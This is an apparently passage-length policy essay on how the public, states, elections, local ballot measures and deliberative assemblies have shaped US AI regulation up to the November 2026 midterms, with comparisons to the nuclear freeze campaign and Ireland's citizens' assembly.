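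The most important pressure therefore fell on a few Republicans, and much of it came from state officials defending their powers and from Nashville's music industry. Parents whose children had died after online harm also wrote to Congress. Wide public support for AI rules probably made it safer for Republicans to defy their leaders, but nobody has shown that it changed any particular senator's vote. The case does show that appeals to an AI race with China can fail. Supporters of the ban said a patchwork of state laws would help China, but nearly every Republican senator eventually voted against the ban.

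### State laws and the attempts to override them

The vote left states free to write their own rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. It requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027 and generally gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy and barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

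The Trump administration has kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court and told officials to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A bipartisan House draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, proposed a statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of the executive measures is a statute.

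They may have had an effect anyway. Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a fellow Republican, and the Senate did not pass it. Four months later Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but defying the White House on AI evidently did not prevent him from winning.

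The main bill in Congress has also changed since the midterm elections of November 2026. The FRONTIER Act, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would originally have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Sixteen days after the election, Trahan published an outline that would let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The timing suggests that the election mattered, but it may have strengthened her bargaining position without changing her mind, since a Democrat has to concede more to a Republican majority when her own party isn't about to take over.

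The industry has a fair complaint about having 50 sets of rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, says some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. This supports a single standard but doesn't justify a weak one. The privacy campaigner Alan Butler replied that Congress could adopt the strongest protections states have written.

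Trump could still veto a strong federal law. The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member votes, Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

### What part AI played in the midterms

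Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 after campaigning heavily against data centres. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them, according to the Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. Surveys seem to disagree wildly about whether this mattered:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Were AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in your vote? (NBC exit poll) | 56% said yes |
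| Were AI data centres crucial to your vote for Congress? (AP Voter Poll) | About 25% said yes |
| What is the most important issue in your vote? (New York Times/Siena, October) | Under 1% named AI and data centres |

All three can be right, because a voter can call five issues "major" but only one the most important. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) reports that AI and data centres ranked tenth of eleven issues in a Gallup poll. The libertarian think tank favours light regulation, but its reading matches the Associated Press's finding that data centres mattered much less to voters than corruption or the cost of living.

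Some of the evidence that AI decided seats is weak. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by then had records favouring AI. We can't tell whether these records hurt them without knowing how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar ones. If most did, the losers' records were typical of their party, and its bad year could explain their losses.

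Ohio provides better evidence. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him by 50% to 45.1%. An internal Republican memo, quoted in Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026), had called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". Republicans had no reason to flatter Brown's campaign, though party officials who expect a defeat tend to look for something to blame. A voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so data centres would have decided the race if they had moved about one voter in 40 from Husted to Brown. That is plausible but unproven. Keith Durkin, who directs an institute that polls Ohioans, warns in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) that worries about data centres are linked to concerns about electricity bills and taxes.

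Election campaigns can also change what politicians promise. David Crowley, the Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, at first opposed a moratorium on data centres. After his Republican opponent attacked him for it, he came to support one.

Money from AI companies' backers had mixed results. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a primary for Congress after a group funded partly by OpenAI's president campaigned against him. But *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two largest networks of AI campaign groups spent $50.7 million on primaries and then put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Not all of this money opposed stricter rules, since one of the two networks, which has ties to Anthropic, supports them.

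### Whether AI will dominate the 2028 election

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026) that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He reasons that AI's abilities double about every four months, that the disruption will soon affect voters personally, and that they will then demand rules.

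The midterms do not yet support the prediction, since under 1% of voters rank AI as their top issue. But public concern can rise quickly. In February 2020 hardly any Americans named disease as the country's main problem, and by April 45% told Gallup it was the coronavirus. A wave of layoffs or a cyberattack that shut down hospitals could raise concern about AI in a similar way.

McGuire's figures are a weaker guide. He writes that the best models of late 2028 will be 250 times more capable than those of early 2026. Eight doublings do give about 250, but at least one of the two studies he cites measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. A model that can work on its own for 250 times as long will not necessarily displace 250 times as many people. Employment data so far show nothing like the job losses he expects will anger voters.

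It may also be hard to tell whether McGuire was right, because a voter who loses her job to AI may tell a pollster that her main concern is the economy, and one whose electricity bill has risen because of a data centre may say the cost of living. A strict test would be whether more voters name AI as their most important issue in 2028 than any other issue. That seems unlikely on present evidence, unless there is a disaster or mass layoffs. His more modest claim, that the federal government cannot go on regulating AI as little as it does now, has held up better.

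### Refusing data centres

Residents have the most direct power over AI where a company needs permission to build. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026 and reports that voters chose new limits or requirements in 40. Other counts differ slightly. In Ohio, Conneaut and Defiance banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, while Granville and Urbana banned all data centres (Trapnell, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, 2026). A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on the data centres that use the most water, and only another public vote can reverse it.

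The public was clearly the cause here. More than half of the ballot measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), and the result of the vote became the rule. The towns are not a random sample, because people tend to organise votes where they are already angry. But about three-quarters of voters nationwide also oppose a new data centre in their community.

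Communities have the best chance of refusing a data centre before construction starts, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. In Memphis, xAI turned an old factory into a huge data centre in about four months in 2024, before most residents knew much about it. Black-led groups challenged the pollution and the lack of public oversight, but the county gave xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines in July 2025. The company has since built a second, larger data centre in the city.

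Blocking data centres locally is also a clumsy way to influence AI itself. More than 500 jurisdictions had passed bans or moratoriums before the election, but that is only a little over 1% of America's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships. A developer can usually go elsewhere, and the residents lose the tax revenue. Most objections concern water, noise and electricity bills, so a company that dealt with those could still build the data centre and train the same model there. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need.

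Governors could do more. The Associated Press had called 34 races for governor, and 12 of the winners supported bans or moratoriums. Bans in several large states would be much harder to avoid, although some construction would probably move abroad.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s is the nearest precedent for a mass movement against a dangerous technology. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and that autumn nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze supported it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected it. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against a Democrat who supported it.

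Historians disagree about whether the campaign achieved anything else. Lawrence Wittner argues that protests in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards arms control. Reagan began saying in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His adviser Robert McFarlane later told Wittner that the White House had feared the movement could reduce support in Congress for new missiles. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also credits the movement with getting the administration to start talks on long-range weapons sooner.

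Others give the credit to Reagan or to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Paul Lettow shows that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the protests. Beth Fischer dates his turn towards conciliation to late 1983 and early 1984, when he became alarmed that the Soviets might mistake a NATO exercise for an attack. The treaty that eliminated a class of missiles came in 1987, after Gorbachev had taken power and the campaign had faded.

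The evidence that protest affected Reagan's language and the timing of talks is fairly good, because people who worked for him said the protests worried them. The evidence that protest produced the 1987 treaty is much weaker. Campaigners who want to slow AI start with some of the advantages the freeze campaign had, including broad support in polls, but that campaign still lost on its central demand.

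### Citizens' assemblies in Ireland and Belgium

Ireland is the usual example of deliberation that changed national policy. Its constitution had banned nearly all abortions since 1983, and most politicians preferred to avoid the subject. In 2016 parliament set up an assembly of a judge and 99 randomly chosen citizens, and the government had to respond to each of the assembly's recommendations. After five weekends on abortion, 64% of the voting members wanted it available for any reason. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations, and the government called a referendum. In May 2018, 66% of voters chose to lift the ban.

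Years of campaigning also contributed to the change, especially after Savita Halappanavar died in 2012 when a hospital refused her an abortion during a miscarriage. In an exit poll for the broadcaster RTÉ, about three-quarters of voters said they had not changed their minds in the past five years. The assembly therefore probably did more to persuade politicians that a vote was safe than to persuade voters. An assembly also does not guarantee success. In 2024 Irish voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes that came from another assembly's work, although the government had altered the wording.

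Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in 2024, while it chaired meetings of the European Union's governments. Sixty randomly chosen people met for three weekends and agreed on nine messages, according to *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* (Davies, 2024). They wanted more European investment in AI but worried about its effect on the environment and about deepfakes, which Press Club Brussels says EU policy did not sufficiently address.

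The panel had little chance of changing the law because it presented its conclusions on 25 May, four days after EU governments gave their final approval to the AI Act. The prime minister thanked the participants and said it was "up to us to continue the work", according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. Two weeks later he lost an election and resigned. The panel's messages were also easy to accept without acting on them. Missions Publiques, which helped run the panel, describes them in *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* as a general direction rather than specific measures. The Irish assembly, by contrast, had voted on options that a government could put into law.

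Weinberg (2026) writes in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that newer publicly sponsored consultations on AI still largely fail to show participants how the organisers used their input.

### Companies that ask the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles, and used it to train a small version of Claude. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. About half the public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The model performed as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

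It was a research model, and Anthropic did not replace Claude with it. But when the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle from this project about respecting disability rights. This is unusually good evidence of influence because the company named the source, but the change was very small. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution, which its staff wrote with comments from outside experts.

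Meta's forums were larger and more carefully designed. Meta says they inform its work, but it is hard to trace a particular change in its chatbots to them. The press has had a clearer effect. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, and Meta removed the passage after the reporters asked about it. Meta's earlier forum on chatbots and romance did not guard against this, because participants can judge only the rules a company chooses to show them.

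A company could make its consultations more meaningful by promising in advance to publish a reply to every recommendation, including the ones it rejects. It still wouldn't have to follow the advice, but people could see when it didn't.

### Objections to giving the public more say

A citizens' assembly addresses the objection that ordinary people have too little time and knowledge to make AI policy by giving a few of them time to study it and question experts. Many of the questions are also about values. An engineer can estimate how often a model will help someone make a weapon, but she has no special authority on how much risk is worth a faster cure for cancer. The harder problem is that the rest of the public still has not studied the question. Ireland's failed referendums of 2024 show that voters may not follow an assembly's lead, so its members have to explain their conclusions to the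 public as well as to ministers.

The South Korean case shows that a government can organise a deliberation and not get the answer it wanted, but organisers can still steer the result by choosing the questions, the experts and the software. Weinberg gives the example of 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary may put those 200 in a vague category or leave them out. Private companies control most of these tools, and public bodies often lack staff who can check them. Organisers could show participants how the software classified their comments and let them correct any mistakes. Participants should also be able to add questions to the agenda.

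Deliberation may also be too slow for AI. Ireland took a little over two years to get from the assembly's first meeting on abortion to legal abortions. If AI's abilities double every four months, they would double six times in that period. But the assembly spent only five months on abortion, and parliament, the referendum and the legislation took most of the rest. Congress has spent far longer than five months arguing about state AI laws. Hurrying the deliberation would save little time and could make it worthless. Citizens can also consider questions that do not become obsolete with the next model, such as who should have the power to stop a dangerous release. Fiefia cites AI's speed as a reason to oppose a three-year federal ban on state rules. He says "three years is a lifetime in AI", and a ban would stop states from correcting mistakes during that time.

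Finally, American voters cannot bind China. They can still decide many questions whatever China does, such as whether the police may use AI to monitor protests or whether an insurer may let an algorithm refuse treatment, but China's choices matter a great deal for the pace of frontier AI. In 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about 18 months. Voters who fear a similar result with AI can support limits that apply only if China also accepts them and inspectors can check, much as the freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop, though they would still depend on a Chinese government that its own citizens cannot vote out.
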